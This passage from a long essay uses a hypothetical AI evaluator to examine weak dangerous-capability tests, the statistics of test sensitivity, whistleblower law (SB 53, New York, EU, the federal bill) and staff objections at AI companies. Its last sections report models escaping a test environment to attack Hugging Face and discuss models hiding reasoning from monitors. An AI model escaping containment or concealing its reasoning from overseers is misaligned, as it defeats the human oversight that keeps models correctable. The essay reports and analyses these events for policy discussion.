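| 60% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |

The last column is p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)], where p is the share of models that are dangerous, s is the test's sensitivity and f is the share of safe models that the test flags.

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. If only 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a model that passes Ruth's test has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. If half are dangerous, the chance is about 30%. Ruth may know the test better than anyone and still have no idea which proportion is closer to the truth. Nobody has 1,000 advanced models to count, so p is a judgement about how likely this model is to be dangerous, given what is known about its training and its predecessors.

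The same figures partly support Ruth's colleague Hana, who thinks the test is too strict. At 60% sensitivity, the test flags 60 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so 43% of the models it flags are safe.

Sensitivity is rarely known, because measuring it requires models already known to be dangerous by some other means. Ruth has ten such models, identified by slower tests, and the hacking test flagged six of them. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 26% to 88%. On the assumptions above, the risk after a pass could range from about 8% at the low end of that interval to 1.4% at the high end.

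Ruth can base an objection on ten models, even though they are far too few to show that the test's sensitivity is 60%. Suppose the executives assume the sensitivity is 95%. A test that good would flag six or fewer of ten dangerous models only about once in a thousand tries, so her result is enough to show that their assumption is wrong. She should claim that the test is much worse than the executives believe, without claiming to know its exact sensitivity.

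Ruth's evidence also depends on the ten models being reasonably independent, because ten versions of one model might all slip past the test for the same reason. And it depends on the slower tests having been right, but Hana suspects that they too gave the models tools no real criminal could afford. If Hana is right about three of the four models that passed the hacking test, it correctly let those three through and caught six of the seven dangerous models. A test with 95% sensitivity would miss at least one of seven about 30% of the time, so Ruth's case would be very weak. Before she sends anything formal, Ruth would do better to check how the slower tests labelled those four models than to refine her statistics.

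### How much evidence each objection needs

The more damage an objection would do if it were wrong, the more evidence an employee should have before raising it. Suppose that questioning a test wastes one hour of a colleague's time if she is wrong and saves the company fifty hours if she is right. Asking is then worthwhile if she has more than about a 2% chance of being right. If a mistaken disclosure would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, she should disclose only if she is more likely to be right than wrong. Nobody can fill in these numbers precisely, but a question in a meeting should require less evidence than a call to a newspaper.

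An insider needs only a reasonable suspicion to ask whether a test is reliable. Ruth should be able to point to some evidence, such as one transcript in which the model broke into the network but the test recorded a failure. She needn't know how often this happens, since she is asking partly to find out. A vague feeling that the test is poor is a reason to read more transcripts before asking, though even a vague question seldom does much harm.

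A formal report needs documented evidence because it obliges other people to investigate and may delay a release. Someone who doesn't know Ruth should be able to check that evidence. She should say which versions of the models and the test she used, how she chose the ten models, what happened with each, and what could explain the results if she is wrong. OpenAI set a good example in its audits by stating how it picked the problems, how many engineers reviewed each, and what counted as a fault.

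The evidence Ruth should document depends on the fault. If she thinks the test depends on a scoring choice, she can rescore the existing results and show both totals. If she thinks a model has memorised the tasks, she can ask it to recite them. If she thinks the test misses dangerous models, she needs examples of dangerous models that passed it. Evaluation awareness is much harder to document, and if managers demanded proof that it had changed a score, nobody could report it. It should be enough for her to show that the model often recognises the test and that nobody has checked whether this affects the result.

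Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 is a useful example because Apollo claimed only that its testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model being misaligned. An evaluator needs much less evidence to say that a test can't support a conclusion than to say that a model is dangerous. Ruth's report will be easier to defend if it makes the first claim, which should be enough to worry executives who rely on the test.

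Ruth needs stronger evidence to disclose her concern outside the company. De George would ask for documents that convince an impartial observer, and Ruth should also have someone outside her team check the analysis first. She should know how the company answered her and whether it relies on other safeguards that she can't see. If it limits hacking requests from customers and watches for abuse, a dangerous model that passes the test may do far less damage than she fears. How much evidence she needs also depends on whom she tells. A regulator can demand the missing data and keep it confidential, so Ruth can go there with a well-documented concern that still has gaps. A journalist usually can't fill those gaps, so she should fill them before going to the press. The legal standard of reasonable belief is separate, because it concerns whether Ruth is protected rather than whether she is right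 to speak.

But "more" can't mean certainty, because the company owns the models, the computers and the test results. Suppose Ruth asks to run the test on another twenty dangerous models and her manager refuses without giving a reason. Her evidence remains thin partly because of him, and it would be perverse if a company could keep her from ever having enough by refusing to run the test. His refusal doesn't show that the test is bad, but it gives her more reason to ask a regulator, who can order the check.

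### Whether an imperfect test beats none

Ruth's manager may reply that every test has faults and that a poor one is better than nothing. On the figures above, he is right. One in ten released models would be dangerous without a test, compared with fewer than one in twenty with Ruth's test. If the company scrapped the test at her request and released models without one, the public would be less safe.

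Ruth isn't proposing that, though. She wants a better test, or at least for executives to know what a pass means. The manager's reply is a defense of having a test, but not of its quality or the weight the company puts on it.

A poor test can also be worse than none if people trust it too much. Suppose that, without a test, the company would restrict what every model can do for hackers, and that this would prevent three quarters of the harm. The 10% risk would then fall to the equivalent of 2.5%. If a pass persuades the executives to drop the restrictions, the risk is 4.5%. Customers and hospitals are then worse off than with no test, even though the test caught 60 dangerous models. METR avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by announcing that its numbers were unreliable and basing its conclusion on other evidence.

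The manager has a better argument when Ruth wants to replace the test at once. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace a flawed benchmark, then had to withdraw the recommendation within about five months. A test may seem better only because nobody has examined it closely. Ruth should therefore hold her preferred replacement to the standard she applies to the old test, and ask the company to run both for a while. If it can run only one, she needs evidence that the new test is better, not just that the old one is flawed.

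### When competent colleagues disagree

Suppose Ruth shows Hana the ten results and Hana isn't persuaded. Hana has the same training and has now seen the same evidence, so Ruth can't dismiss her view merely because it isn't her own. Ruth should become less confident, and how much less depends on why they disagree. She should take Hana's view very seriously if Hana has read all ten transcripts and can explain why three of the models were harmless. Ruth should give it less weight if Hana glanced at the totals and has a bonus that depends on the launch, though Hana could still be right.

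The procedure OpenAI's engineers used to review SWE-Bench Pro would suit Ruth and Hana well. Each engineer formed a view of a task before looking at the automated analysis, so that it couldn't sway them, and then gave a label backed by concrete evidence. They passed disagreements and uncertain cases on for further review. Ruth and Hana could each write down, without conferring, whether a realistic criminal could do serious damage with each of the four disputed models. They could then give the cases on which they differ to someone who doesn't know which of them gave which answer.

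The two of them could also agree in advance on a result that would settle the matter. Say Ruth still thinks the sensitivity is about 60%, while Hana thinks it is about 90%. They find ten more models that both accept as dangerous and run the test on them. If Ruth is right, the test has an 83% chance of flagging seven or fewer. If Hana is right, the chance is only 7%. Ten such models may be hard to find, but even just agreeing on what would count as an answer makes it harder for either of them to explain away the result later.

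Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. OpenAI's engineers and its AI agents differed by 49 in their counts of broken tasks, and their descriptions of what was wrong overlapped in only 74% of cases. But both 27% and 34% are too many broken tasks for a benchmark, so the company didn't need to settle the exact number before withdrawing its recommendation. Likewise, if Hana is right that the test caught six of seven dangerous models, the risk that a model is dangerous after passing is about 1.6%, against 4.5% on Ruth's figure. Both women should want a better test if the company has said it will accept no more than 1%, but if it will accept 3%, they need to find out who is right.

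If they can't, Ruth can still send her memo, as long as it gives Hana's estimate and reasons next to her own. A regulator who receives both estimates can have the disputed models tested again. A reporter can't rerun the tests, so Ruth has a strong reason not to call one while Hana has an answer that Ruth can't rebut.

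## Whether the law protects someone who challenges a rule rather than reports a breach

Suppose Ruth sends the memo, with Hana's estimate next to her own, and the company dismisses her a week later. Her chance of winning a retaliation claim depends first on whether the memo was a protected disclosure, meaning a report for which the law forbids retaliation. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and the states have added their own. Courts in many states also let people sue if their dismissal violates a clearly established public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether such a suit will succeed.

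Many of these laws protect employees who report that their employer broke a rule. Ruth's employer hasn't broken one.

### California's general whistleblower law

LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that something violates a local, state or federal law and reports it to a government agency, her superior or a colleague able to correct the problem.

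"Reasonable cause to believe" is one form of the reasonable-belief standard found in most whistleblower laws. Ruth must actually believe that the company broke the law, and a reasonable person with her training and information must be able to believe it too. She is still protected if an investigation later shows that she was wrong.

The standard excuses mistakes about whether someone broke a rule, but Ruth doesn't believe anyone did. LawAI describes a similar case, in which a company's own tests show that a model can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and a tester warns the government. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect the tester unless the release broke some law.

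SB 53 has made section 1102.5 more useful, because a company that ignores its own published framework now violates state law. The section protects Omar if he hears that a team skipped the hacking test and reports it to the Attorney General, but not if he reports that the test is poor. Ruth might gain protection if she reasonably believes the company has misled the public, for example by citing the model's pass as proof that it can't break into a network. She should then state that belief in the memo, because a complaint about the test's sensitivity alone doesn't disclose a violation.

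Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. Signing a truthful certificate is legal, so the provision wouldn't protect Ruth if she refused to sign.

### SB 53's protection for reports of danger

SB 53 also protects some people who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. Ruth and Lukas almost certainly qualify, but Omar doesn't. LawAI praised an early draft for including contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final act covers only employees.

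Ruth may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack on a regional power grid might meet that threshold, but an attack on one hospital probably wouldn't.

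The incident must also be one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Ruth's fear qualifies if she thinks the model could break into a power company by itself, but probably not if she thinks a criminal will direct it step by step, however many people the attack might kill. LawAI noticed a similar gap in the draft, which wouldn't have protected someone who reported that a model gave excellent advice on attacks with conventional explosives.

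It is also unclear how likely a catastrophe must be, because the act gives no figure. On the earlier illustrative figures, a model that passes Ruth's test has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model had a one in fifty chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. Most people would refuse to board an aircraft with that chance of crashing, but a company's lawyer could call the risk immaterial.

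Ruth can use SB 53's anonymous internal channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if her belief is also reasonable. If it isn't, she could use the channel correctly and still have no claim if the company punished her. Anonymity also doesn't help much in a small team. If only five people have seen the results for the ten models, the head of research can probably guess who reported them.

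### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section of its own. It adds duties for AI developers, so staff will have more violations to report, but it doesn't specifically protect someone who challenges a lawful test as inadequate.

New York's general employment law gives much more protection. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current and former employees, and some independent contractors, who tell a supervisor or public body about an "activity, policy or practice" of the employer that they reasonably believe either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A required test is a policy or practice, so this wording fits Ruth's complaint well. The section also protects someone who objects to such a practice or refuses to take part in it, which could cover a refusal to sign the certificate.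 Before going to a public body, Ruth must usually make a good-faith effort to notify her employer. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception.

Illinois's whistleblower statute also seems to cover concerns that don't involve a breach of the law. LawAI reports that it protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An evaluator in Chicago could rely on this without an AI-specific measure such as SB 315.

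Neither law helps Ruth while she works in California. A colleague in the company's Manhattan office could send the same memo and have a much better claim.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. Because the act requires state-of-the-art testing, an evaluator in the EU who has reasonable grounds to believe that her company is using an outdated test can report a suspected infringement.

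Even if the test is the best available, the directive may cover her. It defines breaches to include acts and omissions that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules, as well as unlawful ones. A testing rule exists to find dangerous models, so an evaluator could argue that a company defeats the rule's purpose if it complies by using a test it knows will miss many of them. This is the closest any of these laws comes to describing a weak mandate. The argument is much weaker if the company openly admits what the test misses and no better test exists, because the company is then serving the rule's purpose as well as anyone can.

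The directive covers people who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and the staff of suppliers. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They may go public if they have reported to an authority and it takes no appropriate action, usually within three months. They may also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public. If the employer then harms them, the law presumes that it did so because of the report unless the employer proves otherwise.

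Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, and some protect more reports than the directive requires. Ireland's law also protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken a law.

Ruth works in California, so she can't count on any of this. If she sends her figures to the European AI Office and her company dismisses her in San Francisco, a European court may have no power over the dismissal. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among those she may tell. Section 1102.5 refers only to local, state and federal rules, so a breach of European law probably doesn't count as a violation under it.

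### What the federal bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five co-sponsors, would give AI staff across the United States the same protection. An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against someone for reporting either of two problems. One is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. The other is an "AI violation", which the bill defines in two ways:

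- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Ruth's complaint involves neither theft nor federal law, so she would rely on the last of these. She need not prove the danger or the failure, as long as she reasonably believes both exist. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as acting in good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter, because a sincere belief can still be unreasonable.

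The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees and which courts have interpreted for decades. In 2010 a federal appeals court sided with Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the United States Park Police, who had told a newspaper that thin patrols were making a parkway near Washington more dangerous. She was complaining about staffing, not reporting a crime. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Ruth would have a strong case on severity and a reasonable one on timing, since the launch is weeks away. Her case would be weakest on likelihood, because she knows that the test misses dangerous models but not that this model is dangerous.

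Sayidali and colleagues argue that this standard suits AI better than SB 53's because it doesn't require a catastrophe. They say it is unclear whether present law would have protected someone who warned the government that an OpenAI model might break out of a test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, as one later did.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" would cause Ruth more difficulty. Her company would say that it responded to the danger by running the prescribed test. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They say employees would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, while an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. This slightly overstates the burden, because the bill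 requires only a reasonable belief. But courts would still have to decide when a test is so poor that relying on it isn't an appropriate response, and staff would have to wait years for the answer.

### Who is covered and what they could recover

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. Omar would have the same protection as Ruth if his second-hand information gave him a reasonable belief. Staff could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, their own supervisor or anyone at the company they reasonably believe can address the problem, but the list does not include the press.

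Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If no final decision came within 180 days, she could sue in federal court before a jury. She would have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. The company couldn't use a contract to make her give up these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

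Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill proposes six years for filing a claim. That could mislead staff, because the six-year limit applies to lawsuits, and an employee can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. Under the bill, complaints follow the procedure in an airline whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file, so an employee who waited a year would probably lose her claim.

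### Where the federal proposals stand

Legal 500 reported on November 5, 2026, that the bill was still pending. In late September, Senator Chuck Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions has jurisdiction over the bill. Grassley's office counts 22 groups that wrote to the committee's chairman in support, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

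In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as essential. But on July 14 the Senate voted only 50 to 46 to open debate on its version, too few votes to proceed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version eight days later. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

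The House version contains a separate programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities at the Pentagon. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) says the draft programme would let contractors' staff make protected disclosures about systemic weaknesses that create safety risks. That could include a poor test on a model sold to the military. However, the only protection in the draft is that a good-faith report won't by itself lead to "adverse contract action". This would reassure Ruth's company about its contracts, but it wouldn't stop the company from punishing her for the report.

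A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, could take protection away. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft includes its own whistleblower provisions but would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If that removed SB 53's duties, section 1102.5 would still apply as a general employment law, but AI staff in California would have fewer violations to report under it.

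### When reporting flaws is part of the job

Even if a weak test counts as a danger, Ruth's company can still argue that her memo was ordinary work and not whistleblowing, because it pays her to find problems with hacking tests. Lawyers call this the problem of duty speech. If a court accepts the argument, the law gives the least protection to critics who know the test best.

The best-known American case is *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo saying that a sworn statement used to get a search warrant contained serious errors. He said his superiors then punished him. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

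That decision doesn't apply to private companies, but courts have used similar reasoning under ordinary statutes. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a retaliation claim from a personnel director who had warned her company that it might be breaking the law on overtime pay. The court reasoned that advising on such matters was her job, so she hadn't stepped outside it to assert anyone's rights. In 2001 another court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act didn't cover federal employees who reported wrongdoing through normal channels as part of their assigned duties. Congress reversed most of that in 2012, though federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still have to prove more than others do.

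Other decisions favour Ruth. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that a quality inspector at a nuclear plant was protected when he reported safety problems internally, because regulation of nuclear plants depends on inspectors who can report problems without fear. In 2010 the Labor Department's review board held that a law protecting people who report fraud at public companies covers reports that employees make as part of their job.

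California and New York explicitly cover reports that employees make as part of their job. California's section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", and New York's section 740 has a similar clause. SB 53's own protection for reports of danger has no such clause, but it covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address risk. If a court excluded reports made as part of the job, that protection would cover almost nothing.

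The federal bill has no such clause, and none of the amendments Gitau and colleagues propose would add one. The bill's text favors Ruth because it protects telling a supervisor about a danger and makes no exception for people paid to do so. But its central phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, and an employer could argue that the old decisions about duty speech still apply. Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's dozen or so words.

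Until it does, the mildly worded memo least likely to anger Ruth's manager may also give her the least legal protection, because a court could read it as routine engineering that disclosed nothing. If nobody acts on the memo, then filing a formal report that names a specific danger to the public would give her a better legal claim.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's amendments

Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill but want Congress to strengthen it. They published these proposals in July 2026, along with the recommendation to delete "failure to appropriately respond":

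| Gap in the bill | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| It covers violations of federal law only | Add violations of state laws on AI |
| It doesn't protect refusing an order or helping a colleague report | Protect both, if the employee reasonably believes the order would break the law |
| It leaves out many outside evaluators | Cover anyone given access to an AI system under a written agreement |
| It doesn't mention shares | Count them in the doubled back pay |
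| It doesn't mention visas | Treat withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, and allow the employee to stay and work for up to two years at a time |
| The employee must show that her report contributed to the retaliation | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the report |
| Secrecy agreements can deter staff even if they are unenforceable | Forbid agreements that could discourage a protected report |
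| Relief comes only after the employee wins | Let a court protect her job while the case continues |
| Employers pay no fine | Fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime |
| It doesn't protect going public | Protect it if other channels have failed or would be futile, or the danger is imminent and serious |

Deleting the phrase about appropriate responses would help Ruth most, because she could then rely on the danger alone. The proposal on refusing orders would not help her, because it covers only orders to break the law. New York's law is better on this point because it protects refusing to take part in a dangerous practice.

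The clause on shares would greatly affect how much she could recover. Suppose that each year she earns $300,000 in salary and $500,000 in vesting shares. If she wins her case a year after losing her job, double her lost pay would be $600,000 counting only salary, or $1.6 million counting shares as well. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested shares as unsettled and say one court has held that stock options are not wages.

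The proposed definition would fill an important gap by covering outside evaluators who have access under a written agreement. A researcher at an independent testing organisation works for that organisation, not for the developer whose model she tests. Under the bill as written, she might have no claim if the developer cut off her access because she had told a regulator about a weak test. She may also see the test more clearly than Ruth does, since she has no shares in the company.

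The visa clause matters more to Lukas than any payment. A court might award him double back pay two years later, but he would have left the country long before then.

### The case against broad protection

Companies have good reasons to oppose a law that protects every disclosure. LawAI points out that a company could steal a rival's model or research methods by hiring one of the rival's employees and having the employee describe the theft as a safety disclosure. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. A public report on a model's dangerous abilities could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them.

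Current trade secret law is much narrower. A 2016 federal statute lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ruth suspects no violation, so the statute might not protect her if she sent the hacking tasks to a regulator. She can usually avoid the problem by reporting the test's sensitivity without including the tasks. LawAI suggests protecting reports of danger only if they go to a designated government office that can keep secrets, which would meet most of the companies' objection.

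The initiative's proposal on public disclosure is harder to defend on this point. It would exclude classified information, but a private company's hacking tasks usually aren't classified. Ruth might therefore be protected if she published everything the test misses, as long as she believed the danger was imminent and serious. A better clause would protect only disclosure of the information needed to make the danger clear, such as the test's sensitivity.

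Unfounded claims are another worry. Suppose a tester who expects to be fired on Friday for careless work reports on Thursday that a test endangers the public. Under the 90-day presumption, the law would treat his dismissal as retaliation until the company proved otherwise. Good records of his mistakes should be enough, but the company would have to pay lawyers to present them. If a court disbelieved the company, the proposed fine could be as high as $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Managers might reasonably keep a bad tester rather than take that risk, which would make evaluations worse.

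The reasonable-belief standard should defeat most baseless claims, but it is less effective at excluding ordinary disagreements between experts. Hana thinks the hacking test is too strict, Ruth thinks it is too weak, and both are reasonable. If the law protected every such opinion, it would protect nearly everything an evaluator wrote. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes complaints about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes the complaint reveals something more serious, such as a substantial and specific danger. The same limit would suit AI evaluators. It would exclude an argument about whether to run a test for two weeks or three, but not a documented warning that the test passes models able to shut down a power grid.

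A broad law could also make companies more secretive. Wiley Rein expects that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon if staff can report almost any weakness in them. A developer might also give fewer employees access to its test results, or choose not to measure a test's sensitivity. This is a real risk, but companies can already hide results from their staff, and weaker protection gives employees who do see them less reason to speak up.

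### Legal protection and moral duty

A whistleblower law bars employers from punishing people for speaking, but it doesn't oblige anyone to speak, and it doesn't determine whether speaking is wise. Under the federal bill, Ruth would be protected if she took her figures to a member of Congress before checking how the slower tests labelled the disputed models, as long as her belief was reasonable. She would still be wrong to skip that check, because it is easy and might show that she was mistaken.

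A lack of legal protection doesn't make silence acceptable. Legislators often protect only reports of lawbreaking, partly because courts can identify a violation more easily than a danger, so Omar can infer very little from the limits of that protection about what he owes the public.

The law affects how much anyone can reasonably demand of staff. If Ruth moved to the Manhattan office, she would have no better reason to think the test was weak, and her signature would contribute just as much to the release. But she would have a real claim if the company dismissed her for refusing to sign, so career risk would excuse her less. It would still excuse her somewhat, because a lawsuit may take years and a rival that quietly declines to hire her will seldom leave evidence. In California, where the law doesn't protect a refusal to sign a truthful certificate, she could more fairly plead career risk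 as an excuse for signing.

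## What has happened when AI company staff objected

Ruth can't tell from the statutes that cover her how her company would react to her memo. The way AI companies have treated earlier objectors is a better guide, though an uneven one. Most of the public cases come from OpenAI, and most concern security or the speed of development rather than whether a test detects what it should.

### Company channels and who knows about them

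OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January, which protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or the company's own policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had sent OpenAI a detailed critique of the 2024 version. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new one the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. That gives the lawyers a reason to consider the company's legal exposure before they consider whether a test works.

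Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed companies' arrangements, though it described three internal channels for safety concerns. It has since published a policy on reports that it is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to check compliance through internal and external reviews, but couldn't yet tell how the new policy fits with Anthropic's other reporting rules, or on what basis Anthropic considers such reports legally protected. The policy would do little for an evaluator in Ruth's position, because her company is complying with its framework.

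The other companies have disclosed less. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that predates Anthropic's publication, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had disclosed that they had whistleblowing policies but had not published them. Four companies told the Future of Life Institute that their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. That standard would suit Ruth, whose evidence comes from ten models.

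In *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI argues that a policy protects staff who report breaches of a safety framework only if it gives them rights they can enforce in court. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But in September 2025, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, which includes such protections.

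AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at the leading AI companies and found that a large share did not know of, or did not understand, their company's internal reporting system. One said they felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers were automatically notified when somebody took the training on internal whistleblowing.

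AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and those who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. The finding is still plausible, because the people in the cases below mostly objected by email, on Slack or in conversations with senior colleagues, and none of the public accounts describes a formal report through a whistleblowing channel. AIWI is running a survey of staff across the leading companies, developed with Coventry University, that may produce firmer figures.

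### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The workers say the company added no security protocols, according to Business Standard's copy of the article.

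The newspaper saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the warning was given. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the workers, who spoke without permission. OpenAI has since said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a short summary attached to the Straits Times' copy of the article. Independent security researchers gave the Times a similar account. They had found bugs that exposed staff messages and could have exposed the company's code, and they said OpenAI at first disregarded them.

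The executives' reply was poor by the standards of the day they sent it, because the employees had asked whether the monitoring was adequate and the executives answered with a launch date. Still, it is easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight. Nobody has shown publicly that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. Executives at a large company may also receive dozens of warnings a year, and reporters look for the ones that preceded a disaster.

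The two employees were worried about security during tests, whereas Ruth worries that a dangerous model will pass a test. A test can have one of these faults without the other. For example, a hacking test with a sensitivity of 95% could still endanger the public if the model can leave the test environment while taking it. But the same executives hear both complaints shortly before a release, and fixing either problem takes time.

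Writing their concerns down also gave the employees a record of them. If they had raised the problem only in a meeting, the executives could later have said they didn't remember it, and the reporters would have had only one person's word against another's.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon's resignation

After the attack, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, described it as a request to the US government. She counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at these companies (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

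If her guess is right, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Some will have disagreed, and others may have agreed but feared for their jobs. Signing was safer than sending a memo alone, because a company can't easily fire a tenth of its staff. The signatories were also asking a public authority to set the pace, so nobody could fairly accuse them of trying to set it themselves.

OpenAI had meanwhile let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Their account of the agents' behaviour alarmed Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic. Days after it appeared, he resigned publicly and said that some of the people building AI thought it could well kill everyone. His warning spread widely and reached lawmakers.

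Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing. On September 12, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

This is the most impressive response to staff objections in the public record, but it is hard to say what caused it, because the attack, the letter, the outside investigation and Coxon's resignation all came within about two months. The executives might have said the same things after the attack alone. A company also gives up nothing by endorsing a slower pace until it actually slows down.

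The promise to outside evaluators was more concrete, and it is relevant to weak tests even though the letter was about pace. An evaluator from METR working inside Ruth's company, with no shares in it and no launch bonus, could look at her ten models and tell the executives whether she was right. But Ruth could show him her results only if the company's confidentiality rules allowed it, and within three weeks OpenAI had dismissed three people in a dispute over what its own rules allowed staff to share.

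### What the three dismissed researchers had raised

On October 1, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the preceding months and draws on both sides.

Balesni's main concern was whether humans could still follow a model's reasoning. Testers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing down less of it. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

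By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

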